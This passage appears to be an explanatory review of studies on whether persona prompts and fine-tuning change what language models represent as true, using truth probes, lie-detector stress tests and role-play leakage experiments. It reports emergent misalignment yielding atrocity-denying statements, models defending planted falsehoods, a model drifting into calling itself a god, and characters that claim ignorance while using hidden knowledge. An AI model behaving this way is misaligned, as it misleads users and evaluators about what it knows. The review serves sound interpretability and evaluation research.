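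The researchers' system prompts set firm limits on what each character knew. Darwin's prompt ruled out genetics, DNA and all science after 1882, and included an instruction never to break character. When asked about the character's name, birthplace and occupation, Llama answered in character every time and Qwen did so 96.3% of the time.

The researchers then wrote 120 statements of each kind for every persona. "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" is false, but Darwin would have believed it. Other statements were false and he would have known it, or were true but discovered too late for him. The probe had learned from 800 true and 800 false statements with no persona. This table shows how much its score changed when a persona prompt came before the statement, averaged over the 15 personas on Llama:

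| Statement | Change in probe score |
|---|---|
| True, and accepted at the time | −1.61 |
| True, but discovered too late for the character | −1.73 |
| Simple facts true in any era | −2.38 |
| False, but believed at the time | −0.91 |
| False, and rejected at the time | −1.88 |
| Obviously false in any era | −1.99 |

Every score fell, even for simple facts that any character would know. A lower score therefore doesn't show that the model has stopped representing a statement as true, and only differences between the rows are informative. Scores for modern discoveries fell by 1.73, only slightly more than the 1.61 for truths the character would have accepted. If the prompt had removed the model's knowledge of what the character couldn't know, scores for modern discoveries should have fallen much further.

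The researchers also tested truths that the character's era would have rejected, such as germ theory for someone who lived before the 1850s. With the persona prompt, these did not score significantly lower than truths the era accepted. This is the study's closest equivalent to an exam question that the character would answer incorrectly, and the model seems to have retained the knowledge. The two sets of truths covered different topics, though, so this comparison is rougher than the one between the two kinds of falsehood.

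### The character's own errors

Falsehoods the character would have believed fell by only 0.91, about half as much as those the character would have rejected. At a later layer, the gap between the two was 0.86, and it was positive for all 15 personas. The prompt therefore affected more than the model's choice of words. In the table, the falsehoods the character would have believed also moved 0.70 closer to truths accepted at the time. This shift falls well short of representing the aether as real, but it is some evidence that role-play affects how the model represents truth.

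Part of this gap may depend little on the particular character. In another version of the experiment, the researchers replaced the system prompt with 32 first-person facts about the character's life. On Llama, the gap was 0.88 with the right person's facts, 0.67 with facts from other characters' lives and 0.33 with neutral encyclopaedia facts, so any historical biography seems to produce most of the effect there. On Qwen, only the right person's facts produced a gap.

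The figures in the table come from layer 30. When Sturgeon and colleagues put ordinary true and false statements into the chat format, Llama's probe did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. At layer 56 it ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time, so the gap of 0.86 measured there is more trustworthy than the figures in the table.

### How far training can move represented truth

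A probe that never registered a change would be useless as evidence that knowledge survives. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore compared prompting with three kinds of further training, which alter the model's weights:

- **Fine-tuning on in-character answers.** The model learns from 300 questions per persona, with answers that another model wrote in character.
- **Character training.** The researchers write a short description of the character's voice and worldview. The model learns to prefer answers that follow it over its own out-of-character ones, and then learns from reflective self-descriptions in the character's voice.
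- **Emergent misalignment.** Training on a narrow set of harmful examples, here bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. It involves no assigned character.

They put the results on a common scale, on which 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones:

$$z = \frac{s - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}$$

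They also tested behaviour. The model stated a falsehood and then had to respond to "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", or to a new question whose answer depended on the falsehood. These are the results for Llama:

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the falsehood | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
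| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After fine-tuning on in-character answers, the model often withdrew the claim while still speaking as the character. When questioned about truths the character accepted, it defended them 64.9% of the time, so it didn't back down from every challenge.

The three shifts are only loosely comparable. The +0.05 is the direct rise for falsehoods the character would have believed. The +0.124 is the layer-30 difference between the rise for those falsehoods and the rise for ones the character would have rejected, and by layer 56 that difference is +0.201. The +0.28 comes from different statements, which deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. The ratios between the shifts therefore mean little, but their order is believable because in-character answers also ranked far below the other two in the behavioural tests.

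System prompting is at the low end. On Qwen, where the researchers also used this scale for a persona prompt, the character's errors moved only 0.033 further towards "true" than other falsehoods did, and the difference was positive for nine of the 15 personas. An identity prompt can evidently produce complete role-play while barely changing what the model represents as true.

### What a probe may be measuring instead

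Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that a truth probe may pick up how plausible or likely a statement is. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues showed how serious this problem can be. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models 15 personas who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a Ptolemaic astronomer. They kept only questions that the models reliably answered correctly as the ordinary assistant. For each question, they placed the assistant's true answer and the persona's false one after the same persona prompt and checked which a probe scored higher.

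They also built a test in which following an instruction conflicts with being right. The system prompt demands an answer in square brackets, and the question is 7 + 6. The two candidate answers are "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is wrong but in the right ones. The scores below are for Llama and give the share of comparisons in which the probe put a true answer above a false one, so 0.5 is chance:

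| What the probe learned from | Persona test | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in plain text | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Chat format, plus questions where the prompt demands a wrong answer | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The plain-text probe nearly always preferred the obedient wrong answer. This matters for identity prompts because they are instructions, and a falsehood that suits the character follows them. A probe that partly measures obedience would penalize Darwin's errors less than other falsehoods, which is the pattern Sturgeon and colleagues found. Their probe was also trained on plain text, but they read it at layer 56, whereas von Klinski and colleagues read theirs at layer 18, so the score of 0.607 doesn't apply directly to the layer 56 probe. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that the direction in the activations that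 separates what a character would endorse from what it would reject is almost unrelated to the truth direction, which counts against the simplest version of the objection.

The last row of the table is the strongest evidence that the model's knowledge survives a persona prompt. After a prompt such as "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", Llama's activations still separated true answers from false ones almost perfectly. The perfect score on the brackets test is less impressive because von Klinski and colleagues trained the probe specifically to remove that weakness. Other weaknesses probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, one earlier probe passed the brackets test and two similar ones but scored only 0.171 on the persona test.

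A model's internal representation of what is true can also reverse during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B that still worked when a prompt told the model to give opposite answers. They then replayed a conversation in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. On questions about chakras, the probe then scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The model's own accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on basic science fell from 99% to 95%.

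Lampinen and colleagues attribute this reversal to role-play. When they had the model play both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the probe's output changed each time the model switched sides. If the model had lost the knowledge, it would not have recovered it with each change of speaker. The reversal was also much weaker after openly fictional stories, and the smallest Gemma model they tested barely showed it.

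If the probe still separates right answers from wrong ones under an identity prompt, the model has kept the information. A failed probe is less conclusive, because the model may have lost the information or the role may have changed how the model represents it.

### Characters who have never heard of a product

Probes require a model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Google don't provide for their leading models. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to look for hidden knowledge using only a model's replies, with tests on three versions of GPT-5.6 and two of Gemini 3.5 Flash.

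The researchers collected 178 obscure but real items, including food supplements, household chemicals and companies. For each one they invented a twin with a similar name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk, and discarded any twin that one of the tested models claimed to recognise. A model playing someone with little knowledge of the subject then rated the real item and its twin from 1 to 7, after a prompt saying that this person had never heard of the item. If the model set its knowledge aside, the two ratings should be the same on average.

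Two of the models were asked directly, 96 times each, whether the character knew a real item, and neither ever said yes. But in the ratings, items with a good record scored 0.324 points higher than their twins (95% confidence interval 0.243 to 0.407). The difference was positive for all five models, ranging from 0.188 to 0.407, and for 72 of the 88 items.

A real name may sound better than an invented one, so the 90 items with a bad record are a useful check. Overall they scored about the same as their twins (+0.077), but that average combines opposite results. Household chemicals and food additives, where the question was close to the item's known hazard, scored 0.359 lower than their twins. Companies and civic organisations scored 0.438 higher, on questions such as how likely the character was to buy from them. Familiarity alone would not make a hazardous chemical seem less safe than an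 invented one, so some of what the model knew about the chemicals probably affected the ratings. Lee and colleagues noticed this split only after seeing the overall result. They also caution that the spelling of a name can suggest whether a product is good or bad.

The leak is small. When the same models played an expert who could use everything they knew, they rated good items at least 2.8 points above bad ones. Most of that knowledge stayed out of the ignorant character's ratings, as it should in good role-play. But the character's statement that it didn't know an item didn't show whether the model knew it.

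### Characters who repeat what they could not hear

The other October study, *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), tested information that was in the prompt. Zhang wrote 480 short scenes like those in a video game. In one, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a companion asks a character who doesn't speak Spanish what the mechanics said. The prompt includes the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the character knows. In other scenes, the speech is in English, and the prompt notes that the character can't hear it.

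A model might mention a warehouse by luck, so every scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. The measure of leakage subtracts the guesses:

$$D = P(\text{mentions its own scene's fact}) - P(\text{mentions the twin's fact})$$

Across 11 open-weight models, $D$ was 66.7 percentage points for speech the character couldn't understand and 72.2 points for speech it couldn't hear. Misreading the prompt explains little of this. When Zhang asked separately whether the character could understand the speech, ten of the models were right in at least 87% of scenes, and in the scenes they got right the leak was 68.4 points. Some replies stated the character's limit and still leaked what was said, such as one in which the character said it couldn't understand a word and then mentioned the parking lot.

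The leak also affected what characters did. When the models had to choose between two places to search, the hidden fact moved their choice by 49 to 63 points. Models told to write the line as the scene's author leaked nearly as much as models told to be the character. This suggests the models were continuing a story whose facts were available to them.

Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 leaked at most 1 point, Claude Opus 5.5 at most 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 9. These five models still used the same information about 99% of the time when the character was allowed to have it. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, leaked 26.0 points when the prompt only listed the character's languages, but 3.0 when it reasoned for longer.

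The prompt's layout could matter as much as the model. In a second set of prompts, Gemma-4-31B leaked no unheard speech on the question about what was said. When Zhang changed only how the prompt arranged the scene's facts, the leak rose to 62 points.

These scenes show that telling a model its character lacks some information doesn't remove that information from the model's processing. The best models can selectively leave it out of their answers, so an evaluator can't infer from an omission that the model lacks it. The scenes don't test whether knowledge stored in the weights survives such an instruction, because the hidden fact is in the prompt.

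### From facts to exam questions

The studies of stored knowledge suggest that when a model playing a character fails on a fact it otherwise knows, refusal or role-play is a more likely explanation than capability loss. This fits the results from forced answers, which can also be right when the model refuses in character. The evidence is weaker for exams under social identities, because none of these probe or leakage experiments gave a model an exam as a religious or disabled person, and most of their questions required recognising a fact. A model could represent aab as the right output of the Python question when it sees that answer, yet make mistakes in a longer calculation because the identity prompt disturbed one of the steps.

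*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) comes closest to studying a model's internals during an exam. It used MMLU and identities such as "Asian student" and "good student". Changing the identity changed the option probabilities very little, so Poonia and Jain focused on questions the model got right under one identity and wrong under another. They ran the model with the failing identity, replaced one layer's output with its output from the successful run, and measured how much the right option gained. In Llama 3.2 1B, the gains were largest for parts of the first three layers, which process the identity word, and for attention in layers 9 to 11, which passes information between tokens.

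This shows that a single identity word can alter the computation that leads to an answer. It doesn't show whether the altered computation is role-play or capability loss, since either could begin when the model processes that word. Poonia and Jain also chose questions on which the identity had made a difference, so the result shows where the effect arises but not how common it is. The largest of their three models has only 3 billion parameters.

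An evaluator with an open-weight model could use the probe to test the refused questions. The evaluator adds each of the four options as the model's answer after the identity prompt and the question, and the probe scores each one. Suppose the right option scores highest on 24 of 32 refused questions without the identity and on 23 with it. The model has then kept the information it needs to recognise those answers, even if it doesn't give them. If the number with the identity falls to 9, close to the 8 expected from guessing, the model may have lost the capability, or the role may have changed the representation.

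The probe's training should include questions where the prompt demands a wrong answer, so that the probe doesn't simply learn to pick whichever answer the prompt demands. The probe should also score well on the same exam when the model is given no identity. Like first-token scoring, it may still fail on questions that take several steps to answer.
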